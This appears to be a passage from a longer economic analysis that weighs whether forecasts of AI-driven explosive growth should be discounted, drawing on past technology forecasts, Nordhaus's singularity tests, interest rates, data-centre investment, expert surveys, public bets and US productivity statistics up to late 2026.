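### Which mistakes concern growth?

| Who and when | Use of past experience | Deadline | What productivity did |
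|---|---|---|---|
| Malthus and Ricardo, 1798–1817 | Relied on it: population growth had always absorbed the gains | None | Rose slowly at first, then far more than they thought possible |
| Triple Revolution committee, 1964 | Rejected it: machines needed little human help | The very near future | Grew no faster, then slowed after 1973 |
| US automation commission, 1966 | Relied on it: the data contained no sharp break | 1976 | Grew no faster, then slowed after 1973 |
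| Solow, 1987 | Made no forecast: computers had not raised measured productivity | None | Grew slowly until 1995, then sped up |
| Council of Economic Advisers, 1996 | Relied on it: growth had averaged 1.4% since 1973 | 2002 | Grew by about 3% a year until 2000 |
| Greenspan, 1996 | Rejected it: companies' reports contradicted official data | None | Was already speeding up |
| New Economy forecasters, 1999–2001 | Rejected the record before 1995: computers had raised the trend | About 2010 | Grew quickly until about 2005, then slowed |
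| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Rejected it: machines could learn non-routine tasks | 2023 to 2033 | Grew slowly in the 2010s |
| Carmakers, 2016 | Rejected it: cars could learn to drive | 2017 to 2021 | Grew slowly in the 2010s |
| Hinton, 2016 | Rejected it: AI would read scans better than doctors | About 2021 | Grew slowly in the 2010s |
| Most AI forecasters, 2024–2025 | Relied partly on the slower trend before 2024 | Mostly the end of 2026 | No large effect so far, as most expected |

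These people were predicting different things. A forecast can be wrong about what a technology will be able to do, how much customers will pay for it, when it will arrive or how much it will raise output per hour. The carmakers were mainly wrong about timing. Hinton was wrong about how a new capability would affect jobs. The Council of Economic Advisers and the New Economy forecasters were wrong about the economy as a whole.

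Todd's finding mainly concerns capability and revenue. Most of the forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. The revenue that beat expectations is small compared with the economy. $100 billion is about 0.3 percent of American GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad.

The recent record therefore undermines one reason for discounting AI growth forecasts, the belief that AI itself will disappoint. It does not affect the other reasons, because forecasters in 2026 could be far too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics and still be right about GDP. Someone who expects 10 percent growth can fairly point out that experts keep underestimating AI, but also has to explain how better AI will overcome bottlenecks and slow reorganisation.

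### Which objections are new?

People made most of the four objections about computers and the internet long before they made them about AI. In 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution made almost all of the first objection, arguing that machines were becoming as skilled as educated workers, so the supply of labour would no longer limit output. The argument failed because its main premise was false. Computers of the time could calculate and sort records, but they couldn't write a legal brief or prove a new theorem. The premise is much stronger now, although still weak for physical work.

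The third objection, that existing networks will let AI spread quickly, also has a precedent. Enthusiasts in the late 1990s expected the internet to avoid the delays that factories had with electricity. An earlier study for the automation commission did find that new technology was spreading faster, with the average time from a basic discovery to a commercial product falling from 37 years in the early 20th century to 14 after the Second World War. Yet productivity growth slowed a few years after the study, so new products can reach the market sooner without making the economy grow faster.

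As for a new growth regime, the 1964 committee thought cybernation was as different from industry as industry had been from farming. Hanson later used the same two transitions to estimate how fast the next economy might grow. The official New Economy forecasts were far more modest, at around 3 percent growth a year.

The second objection, that AI automates invention, has only a partial precedent. Kishtainy writes that earlier industrial revolutions also brought new methods of invention, and the *Economic Report of the President* described new technologies creating demand for still newer ones. In both cases people did the research. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, but no such machine existed then. Before AI, no working technology did original research largely by itself. Past failures are therefore weaker evidence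 against this objection than against the other three, but there are also no past successes from which to estimate how much growth such a technology would produce.

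## Can the objections be tested?

Many people who expected earlier technologies to change everything gave no figure or no deadline, so it is hard to say how wrong they were. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* points out, for example, that Ray Kurzweil is reluctant to turn his ideas about productivity into numerical forecasts of GDP. To make the four objections testable, their supporters have to predict something that people who discount AI forecasts do not expect, and say when it should happen by.

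| Objection | What should happen if it is right | When people can check | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates thinking | Growth rises well above 2 percent as AI takes over most mental work | Around 2030, if AI keeps improving quickly | AI does nearly all mental work for several years, but output grows no faster |
| AI automates invention | Slow fields such as drug development speed up without hiring many more researchers | Within five to ten years | AI does most research, but only software and mathematics speed up |
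| AI spreads over existing networks | Large productivity gains appear within about ten years of ChatGPT's release | Now, and more clearly by 2032 | Nearly all firms use AI, but their productivity hardly changes |
| AI may change the growth regime | Growth moves far outside its range since 1900 and stays there | Perhaps only once the change has begun | AI and robots do nearly all work, but growth stays in its old range |

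The claim about spread is the easiest to check because firms already use AI. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by another 1.4 percent over three years, or by about the start of 2029. If later surveys show that gain, AI will have raised productivity much sooner than electricity did. If they still show a gain of about 0.3 percent, easy access will not have shortened the delay for the typical firm.

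Invention takes longer to check, since a drug that AI designs this year could spend the next decade in clinical trials. An earlier sign would be a rise in the share of new drugs that pass the first trials.

Bottlenecks complicate any test of the claim about thinking. If AI does 80 percent of mental work and growth is still 2 percent, supporters can say that the other 20 percent is holding output back, and they may be right. The claim therefore can't be properly tested until automation is nearly complete.

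The larger a lasting rise in average growth, the sooner anyone could confirm it. Suppose growth averages 2 percent a year, but recessions and recoveries typically push it 2 points above or below that. If the average rises to 10 percent, one year of data will probably be enough to notice. If it rises to 4 percent, the new average will take about four years to stand two standard errors above the old one, a common threshold for ruling out chance. If it rises to 3 percent, reaching that threshold will take about 16 years. Explosive growth would be obvious soon after it began, but earlier growth figures might not show it coming.

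### When "later" has no date

People who expect large gains from AI can explain weak productivity figures by saying that firms are still reorganising, as in the productivity J-curve. This may be true, but it fits any figures unless they also say when the gains should appear. If productivity is flat in 2027, they can move the expected gains to 2030, and later to 2035.

A forecast like this should still lose some credibility with every year that passes without a boom, although ten such years would not refute it. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50 percent chance that a boom never comes and a 50 percent chance that it starts within 20 years, with each year equally likely. After ten years without a boom, the probability that one is still coming falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or 33 percent. After 15 years, it is 20 percent.

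Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, has made the idea easier to test by saying that the gains have started. In *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports his view that the "harvest phase" is under way after productivity growth doubled in 2025. If growth falls back over the next few years, it will be harder to argue that the gains were merely delayed.

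Sceptics who say that diffusion is always slow protect their claim in a similar way. They can treat weak productivity figures as confirmation, and if people adopt AI quickly, they can reply that using a technology is not the same as adapting to it. Robin Hanson's forecast that AI will take decades to noticeably affect GDP growth is more useful, because a clear effect within a few years would refute it.

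History suggests a reasonable deadline for the sceptics too. American factories became much more productive about 40 years after Edison opened his power station, and the productivity boom from computers came nearly 20 years after personal computers went on sale. On the faster of these schedules, AI's productivity boom would start in the early 2040s. If AI adds a full percentage point to annual productivity growth before 2032, sceptics should concede that diffusion is not always slow. They could fairly ask for evidence that AI caused the increase, such as larger productivity gains in the industries that use AI most.

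### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus asks whether information technology and AI will cross a boundary after which economic growth rises rapidly, and looks for signs that should appear beforehand. He takes growth of 20 percent a year as the threshold.

Hanson describes a typical run of the model in *Failed Singularity Model*, published on Overcoming Bias. Capital improves by a steady 10 percent a year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital, such as computers and software, is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above one, firms buy so much more computing as it gets cheaper that they spend a growing share of their money on it. Economic growth then accelerates even though innovation doesn't, because the part that improves quickly makes up a growing share of the economy.

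Nordhaus derived six tests from this reasoning. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates some of them monthly. It had replaced or dropped others by July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's tracker, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Neutral |
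| Capital receives a growing share of income | Positive, but a century or more from the threshold | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped because the ratio could move either way |
| Information capital makes up a growing share of capital | Positive, but more than a century from the threshold | Mild or strong evidence on three measures |
| Official statistics miss a growing amount of productivity growth | Negative | Dropped for now as too hard to measure |

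Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. But the projected century-long waits come from extending past trends, which people who expect a structural break think will stop applying. A commenter on the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that the tests use fairly little data from a short period and a model with very strong assumptions about technological change. The negative results are good evidence that no boom had begun, but they don't help much in predicting whether one will.

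Models of explosive growth disagree about how the ratio of capital to output would change. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output before a singularity. The Stanford researchers think that may happen at first, but that each machine would eventually produce so much more that the ratio would fall. Nordhaus's negative result on that test is therefore little evidence against their version of explosive growth.

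The Stanford tracker has 12 indicators, including interest rates and energy use. In July 2026 the lab rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". Output growth and both measures of productivity growth were among the neutral ones.

To rate an indicator, the researchers simulate how it could have moved after 2019 if it had stayed near its 2010 level. A value higher than those in 80 percent of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one higher than those in 95 percent counts as strong. Six of the 12 indicators reach at least the mild category, more than the two or three expected by chance, but many of the indicators tend to move together.

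But under this method, a trend can also count as evidence just by continuing. The two indicators with strong evidence, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were already rising before generative AI and have kept rising. Someone who expects AI to resemble earlier technologies would have predicted the same. A faster rise in either would be better evidence for the objections.

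### Do interest rates show what investors expect?

Another way to look for a boom in advance is to ask whether investors are preparing for one. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, so lenders should demand higher interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this idea to infer investors' expectations about AI. The simplest version is a standard equation:

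r = ρ + σ × g

Here r is the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate and g is expected growth. The constant ρ measures how much people prefer the present to the future, and σ measures how much they want to keep their consumption steady. If ρ is 1 percent and σ is 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Fear that AI will kill everyone should also raise rates, because savings are useless to people who don't expect to survive.

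In an earlier blog post, Chow and colleagues estimated how different chances of advanced AI arriving by 2043 would affect the 30-year real interest rate. They assumed that such AI would raise growth to 30 percent a year in most cases and cause extinction in the rest. A 10 percent chance would add 0.5 percentage points to the rate, a 20 percent chance 1.1 points and a 45 percent chance about 3 points. The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6 percent, and the highest real rate in their data was below 5 percent. They concluded that either investors considered rapid change unlikely or the bond market was badly wrong.

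By May 2026 the 30-year rate had risen to 2.7 percent, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). The increase of 1.1 points happens to match the effect of a 20 percent chance of advanced AI by 2043. But real rates had already risen by about two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attributed to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks rather than AI. The later increase could have similar causes.

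In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tried to isolate AI's effect by studying US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields, the interest rates investors earn on the bonds, fell instead of rising. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

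In a simple version of the theory, the average release lowered expected growth in consumption by 0.049 points a year. If those effects had all lasted, 30 releases would have lowered it by about 1.5 points, removing most of the usual 2 percent growth. It is hard to believe that investors responded to better AI in this way. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up to an earlier version of the study, adds to the puzzle by reporting that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

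Economists have proposed several reasons why good news about AI might lower interest rates. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Caleb Maresca models an economy in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe assets falls to almost zero. This can happen, for example, if AI enriches people who own shares while the people who buy safe bonds expect to fall behind. Maresca (2025) had earlier found that changing beliefs about AI could push rates up well before any breakthrough.

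Howard Kung and coauthors suggest in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that lower growth expectations don't fully explain the puzzle. On their account, AI-driven growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower yield.

Chow and colleagues anticipated the objection about inequality and replied that wealthy investors have the most influence on bond prices, so rates should rise even if only a minority expects to become rich. Andrews and Farboodi's results make that reply less convincing but do not show which alternative is correct. If fast growth can make rates rise or fall, neither movement clearly tests the fourth objection.

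Even a perfect measure of investors' expectations would not show whether AI will cause a boom. Investors are forecasting a technology boom too, so anyone who discounts such forecasts would have to consider discounting the investors' forecasts as well.

### What the investment boom implies

Wachter and Wachter instead look at what technology companies spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and are forecast to invest $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027. Firms that expect to profit from so much equipment must expect it to be very productive.

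The calculation starts from the assumption that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year. If investment in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment, the companies owned about $620 billion of it. Suppose they then want m times as much. Over four years they have to buy the additional equipment and keep replacing what wears out:

total investment = 620 × (m − 1 + 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 × m)

Actual and forecast investment from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, which gives an m of about 2.7. In the model, firms want equipment in proportion to its productivity, so productivity in the AI sector must also have risen 2.7-fold. That sector produced about 3 percent of output before the boom, so multiplying its output by 2.7 adds about 5 percent to GDP.

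Wachter and Wachter's highest estimate, an extra 58 percent by 2030, requires two more jumps in productivity of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030. They give each a 50 percent chance because that represents the greatest possible uncertainty. The investment figures support the 5 percent but not these further jumps.

Interest rates may reveal little for another reason. In the model, expected long-run growth rises to about 7 percent a year, but the rate on safe assets rises by only half a percentage point, because people facing such an uncertain future want safe savings.

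Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that investment shows what managers believe, not what AI will do. Managers may be caught up in a bubble, or each company may be building for a market that only one of them can win. Telecommunications companies invested heavily in fibre-optic cables in the late 1990s, at a peak of about 1.5 percent of American GDP, but customers did not need much of the capacity. Anyone applying the same method then would probably have inferred a productivity boom from the spending on cables. AI investment is forecast to reach 2.4 percent of GDP in 2026.

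Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, argued in April that the AI bubble had peaked and that AI's net effect on productivity would be disappointing. A crash in AI shares would support the first claim but not necessarily the second. Caballero (2026) shows how an overoptimistic boom can make an economy permanently richer, because the data centres and other equipment remain after share prices fall. A better test of Wachter and Wachter's estimate is whether customers pay enough for AI to make the equipment profitable before it wears out.

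### Forecasts with dates

The most detailed forecasts for specific dates come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the study surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was for American GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year, half a percentage point above the usual medium-term forecasts.

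They also asked about a "rapid" scenario, in which AI by 2030 surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance, and their median forecast if it happened was growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050. In their written explanations, some said that earlier technologies had taken decades to raise productivity, and others noted that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth. Their forecasts therefore already reflect much of the discounting argument.

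The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives the economists' 80 percent range for growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario as 1 to 7 percent. That leaves roughly a 10 percent chance of growth above 7 percent. Multiplying this by the 14 percent chance of the scenario itself gives about a 1.4 percent chance that both happen, far below the chance given by people who expect explosive growth.

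Tom Cunningham, who compiled published forecasts of AI's effect on growth, had argued that people disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve. Karger and colleagues found instead that most disagreement was about what very capable AI would do to the economy. The two conclusions may differ partly because they draw on different samples. Cunningham's collection includes some extreme forecasts from AI insiders, while opinions in Karger and colleagues' survey varied much more within each group than between groups.

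If Karger and colleagues are right, better AI will not by itself settle the argument. On the median forecasts, economists who became certain of rapid progress would raise their growth forecast by only one percentage point. The useful test is whether growth rises far above 3.5 percent once AI has the abilities described in the rapid scenario. If AI falls short of those abilities, the forecasts for that scenario can't be tested.

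Korinek and colleagues find that the three scenarios from Anthropic's research institute, "modest", "substantial" and "extreme" change, barely diverge until after 2027. Evidence from 2026 therefore settles little, because small economic effects today could mean either that AI's impact will stay small or that a much larger change is just beginning.

By 2030 the scenarios are easy to tell apart. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15 percent a year. Workers receive 45 percent of income instead of 60, and almost 20 percent of people in cognitive occupations are out of work. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and raises unemployment by a tenth of a point. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers about AI's abilities and use imply something close to the substantial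 scenario.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, so no outcome for GDP would prove the scenarios wrong. But their model links AI use to growth in a way that can be tested. If AI did half of cognitive work by 2030 and growth was still 2 percent, either the model or its estimate of the gain from each task would be badly wrong. The scenarios are a poor test of the claim about invention, because faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent in all of them. Korinek and colleagues consider this a likely lower bound, since the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

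### Bets on fast growth

In August 2026 Benjamin Moll, who considers growth of 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline, proposed a bet on explosive growth. The philosopher William MacAskill accepted, and three other people joined them. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The fast-growth side wins if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American GDP per person rises within a year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. Because growth is measured from the peak, a recovery from a deep recession doesn't count. The bettors also agreed to count only humans in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

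The fast-growth side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even on average if the chance of explosive growth is 20 percent. But money may be worth less to people in a much richer world. If the bettors would value each dollar half as much after explosive growth, the break-even probability rises to a third, so the odds do not show exactly what either side believes.

A win for the fast-growth side would be strong evidence against heavy discounting. A peacetime year of 15 percent growth would be extraordinary, because American GDP per person last grew that quickly in the early 1940s, when the government mobilised industry for war. But a win would not show whether automated thinking, automated invention or fast adoption caused the growth, or whether the growth would last.

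A win for Moll's side would be less conclusive. The economy could grow by 14 percent a year from 2027 to 2033, becoming two and a half times as large, and the fast-growth side would still lose. Explosive growth could also begin in 2034. The result would be evidence against an explosion within a few years, but hardly any evidence against one later in the century.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has made longer bets on faster growth. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of his wagers with Ted Sanders and the economist Bryan Caplan, also at 4 to 1. Barnett wins the bet with Caplan if world output rises more than 30 percent above its previous yearly peak in any single year before 2043. A similar jump in energy use would be enough for him to win the bet with Sanders. The stakes are tied to an American share index rather than fixed, because Caplan thought $2,000 would be trivial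 if Barnett was right.

Barnett expects AI workers to multiply much faster than people can raise children. Caplan expects hundreds of bottlenecks, especially political ones such as building permits that take a decade. If Barnett loses the bet, that would not show that bottlenecks were the reason, since AI might not have become capable enough. The energy condition in the other bet is also a weaker test of growth, because data centres could use far more power without producing much that people value.

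Brynjolfsson's bet with Robert Gordon is about a much smaller change. Brynjolfsson wins if American productivity outside farming grows by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from 2020 to the end of 2029. That threshold is slightly below the 2 percent that Brynjolfsson and colleagues' regression predicts for almost any decade, so productivity growth could pass it by returning to normal. A win would count against the view that slow growth in the 2010s was permanent, but it would not be evidence of explosive growth. If Brynjolfsson loses, it would be harder to argue that AI's harvest phase began in 2025, unless growth late in the decade was fast enough to suggest that the gains had only just started.

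## What do productivity and output figures show up to late 2026?

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the figures that will settle Brynjolfsson's bet with Gordon. Output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary data in the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly growth varies a lot, and growth over the whole year was 2.1 percent, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. Gordon will win only if growth averages less than about 1 percent from now until the end of 2029.

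The increase is larger if the comparison starts in 2023. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* reports that business output per hour grew by 2.5 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3 percent from 1996 to 2004. American productivity growth has therefore recovered a little more than half of its decline after the computer boom.

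Economists disagree about whether productivity has entered a high-growth period. Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, find no strong evidence yet of such a shift, but they think recent patterns resemble the mixed signals early in the 1990s productivity surge, before sustained fast growth began.

### Why output per hour can rise without better technology

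TFP leaves out the gains from extra capital and more skilled workers, but it still rises when firms get busier. If a restaurant attracts more customers, its cooks stand around less and make more meals per hour, even though the kitchen is run the same way. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco therefore publishes a version adjusted for utilisation, meaning how hard firms work their staff and equipment.

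The first row below is growth in output per hour minus growth in total factor productivity (TFP) for the year to the second quarter of 2026, calculated from figures in the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*.

| Source of growth in business output per hour | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| More capital per hour and more skilled workers | 0.9 |
| Harder use of workers and equipment | 1.5 |
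| Everything else, including better technology | −0.4 |
| Total | 2.0 |

On this measure, technology contributed nothing to the year's growth. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a rise of 0.07 percent for the year ending one quarter earlier to argue that the apparent technology boom disappears after the adjustment. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, similarly told the Chinese news outlet Yicai in July that, by his calculations, TFP growth had turned negative in 2026, meaning that the same workers and equipment were producing less.

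American firms probably did not lose know-how. Economists can't observe effort directly, so they infer it from data such as changes in hours per worker, and the results are erratic. Within a year, the adjusted series swung from growing at an annual rate of 2.35 percent to shrinking at 2.19 percent. The San Francisco Fed also made its calculation in August, before BLS raised its estimate of second-quarter productivity growth from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. That revision alone could add almost 0.2 percentage points to the figure for the year.

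Flat TFP also doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing. If a firm buys servers and its staff produce more with them, much of the gain is counted as extra capital per hour rather than as TFP growth. The adjusted series is a better measure of whether the economy gets more from the same resources, as it eventually should if invention speeds up.

Estimates of hours worked are another source of error. In March 2026 BLS lowered its estimates of hours for six consecutive quarters but left output unchanged. Together with a new quarter of data, this raised average annual productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, which adds up to roughly 1 percent more output per hour. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues put AI's total effect over three years at less than a third of that increase. Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, took the revised data as a sign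 that AI's gains were reaching the national statistics. But The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* warns that the records used to correct the hours figures leave out unauthorised immigrants who work. If the statistics miss a growing number of their hours, they will overstate productivity growth, whether or not AI is raising productivity.

### Why Federal Reserve staff credit earlier causes

Carollo and colleagues compile data on investment, revenue, adoption, prices, jobs and productivity, most of which they analysed by June 2026. They conclude that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity growth so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

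They argue that generative AI cannot explain a speed-up that was mostly under way by late 2022, because hardly any firms used it before ChatGPT's release that year. This limits how much AI can have contributed but does not rule out a contribution. The earlier causes could have faded after 2022 while AI took their place, and total growth would have looked much the same. The surveys make that less likely, because most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) add in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that executives perceive larger gains than can be measured.

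Carollo and colleagues expect AI to have large and persistent effects on productivity eventually. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying*, accepts their reading of the present and also expects AI to matter later. Carollo and colleagues also find that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because products now include AI features. If statisticians treat some of the improvement in quality as inflation, they will understate how much the software industry produces.

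AI's effect should show up first in the industries that use it most. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, productivity in the information sector, which includes software publishing, has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy. Sceptics ask for this kind of evidence, but it does not separate AI's effect from other changes in the sector. The national effect could also still be small. If, for example, a sector produces 5 percent of output and its productivity growth rises by 4 percentage points, national productivity growth rises by only 0.2 points.

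### What counts as AI?

By contrast, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* that AI is already visible in American productivity statistics. Their reason is that software and software research provided half of the growth in output per hour from 2017 to 2024, or about 1 percentage point of the 2 percent annual average.

The method divides the economy into firms that produce knowledge, such as software and designs, and firms that use it. Software can then raise productivity in two ways:

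contribution = (TFP growth in making software × its share of output) + (growth in software per hour worked × software's share of income)

If software makers produce 4 percent of output and their TFP grows by 5 percent a year, the first part is 0.2 points. If they produced only 0.4 percent of output, the same progress would add 0.02 points. Bontadini and colleagues use this arithmetic to explain why steam took so long to affect productivity. Steam engines improved quickly, but their production did not reach 4 percent of British GDP until the 1860s, about a century after the technology appeared. Software has already reached that share in some economies, so better software should affect national productivity much sooner.

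That is a good argument against applying steam's delays to AI. The claim that AI has produced half of productivity growth is much weaker, because it depends on counting all software as AI. Bontadini and colleagues reason that programmers used to write every rule by hand, whereas machine-learning software learns its rules from data. But firms also spent heavily between 2017 and 2024 on payroll systems, accounting programs and online shops, many of which used little or no machine learning. If AI accounted for a tenth of software's contribution, it added 0.1 points a year instead of 1.

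Their own figures give another reason for doubt. Productivity growth rose 1.2 points after 2017, from 0.8 to 2 percent, and software accounted for half of that increase too. Software must therefore have contributed about 0.4 points from 2012 to 2017, which was also half of growth. Its contribution grew after 2017, the year researchers introduced the design behind today's language models, but its share of growth barely changed. Either AI or a faster spread of ordinary software could explain the larger contribution.

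The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Carollo and colleagues focus on generative AI, which firms have used for about four years, while Bontadini and colleagues measure an industry that is decades old. The narrower definition of AI is the relevant one for deciding whether to discount forecasts about generative AI.

### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because companies have to build data centres. The Harvard economist Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, separates this spending from the gains that come from using AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Some of that would have been spent anyway, so his estimates count only the spending above its earlier trend. That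 excess had reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026.

Most of this money goes abroad. If a company spends $10 million on imported servers and $2 million on an American building to hold them, investment rises by $12 million, but statisticians subtract the imports and GDP rises by only $2 million. Furman assumes imports make up three quarters of the extra spending, or about 1 percent of GDP. In a simulation with the Federal Reserve's main economic model, the buildout has raised GDP by about 0.3 percent since it began in mid-2024. Adding the rise in share prices, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to 0.6 percent. In the model, the Fed also responds to the boom by raising interest rates, which reduces other investment, such as housing.

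These estimates are far smaller than a figure of Furman's that circulated a year earlier, which showed information-processing equipment and software accounting for 92 percent of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). That figure covered investment only, without subtracting imports or adjusting for growth that would have happened anyway. Furman warned at the time that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up for about half of the growth it contributed. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also find that AI investment contributed less to growth in 2025 once they allow for imports.

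Construction spending is a poor test of the case for rapid growth. It raises the level of GDP while companies keep building. In Furman's model, if the data-centre and stock-market booms both end, growth falls by about half a point the following year. Productivity gains from using AI could last, but Furman leaves them out of the simulation and calls the signs of them "debatable and not large". In July he told Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. His preferred forecast was for productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, well short of the 10 percent some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

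### How large an effect would be visible by now?

A rough calculation shows how large AI's effect would have to be to stand out from ordinary variation. In the San Francisco Fed's last four quarters, annualised growth in output per hour typically differed from its average by about 2 points. There are 14 quarters from the start of 2023 to mid-2026 and 72 from 2005 to 2022. Two standard errors of the difference between the two averages come to

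2 × √(2²/14 + 2²/72) = 1.2 percentage points

The actual increase of 1 point, from 1.5 to 2.5 percent, is slightly below this threshold. Four quarters give little basis for judging normal variation, and if growth typically differed from its average by 3 points, the threshold would be about 1.8 points.

| Extra growth from AI each year since the start of 2023 | Extra output per hour by mid-2026 | Would it stand out? |
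|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.3% | No |
| 0.5 points | 1.7% | No |
| 1.2 points | 4.2% | Barely |
| 3 points | 11% | Yes |
| 10 points | 39% | Yes, within a few quarters |

Crossing the threshold would show that growth had changed but not whether AI was the cause. For example, growth fell by almost 2 points after 2004, and economists still dispute why. The calculation is more useful for ruling out large effects. If AI caused the whole 1-point increase and random variation offset another 1.2 points, AI added 2.2 points a year. A larger effect would require something else to have been slowing the economy at the same time.

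A constant effect is also the easiest kind to detect. AI's contribution might instead start small and grow, as in these two invented paths:

| Year | Points added if the effect doubles every year | Points added if it rises by 0.1 every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2024 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2025 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2026 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2027 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 2028 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 2029 | 6.4 | 0.7 |

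By the end of 2026, output per hour differs by only about half a percent between the two paths, less than BLS's revision in March. The doubling path would become visible in 2028, from that year's growth alone.

### What this means for the four objections

The figures are most relevant to the claim that AI spreads quickly over existing networks. Nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, AI has not added several percentage points a year to American productivity growth, so cheap access did not bring large gains at once. The data are still compatible with a milder claim, that the gains will arrive within about ten years. Bontadini and colleagues' results for Europe suggest that access was never the main constraint. European firms could buy much the same software as American ones in the 2010s, yet software contributed less to their productivity.

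Little of the argument about automated thinking can be tested yet, because most firms have handed over only a small part of their mental work. One possible sign is labour's share of output, which would fall if machines replaced workers. It fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the BLS series began in 1947. But capital's share of income was already rising before generative AI, so the new low may just continue that trend.

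Utilisation-adjusted TFP fell over the latest year. Faster invention should eventually raise it, but a drug or material discovered in 2026 could not have affected output by June, so the fall is very weak evidence about AI. The strong growth in the information sector is more encouraging, because software firms can use better research tools almost immediately.

No new growth regime had begun by the autumn of 2026. Productivity growth of 2 to 2.5 percent is well within the range of the past century and slower than in the computer boom. This is very weak evidence against a new regime in the 2030s, because growth would probably look ordinary now whether or not one was coming.
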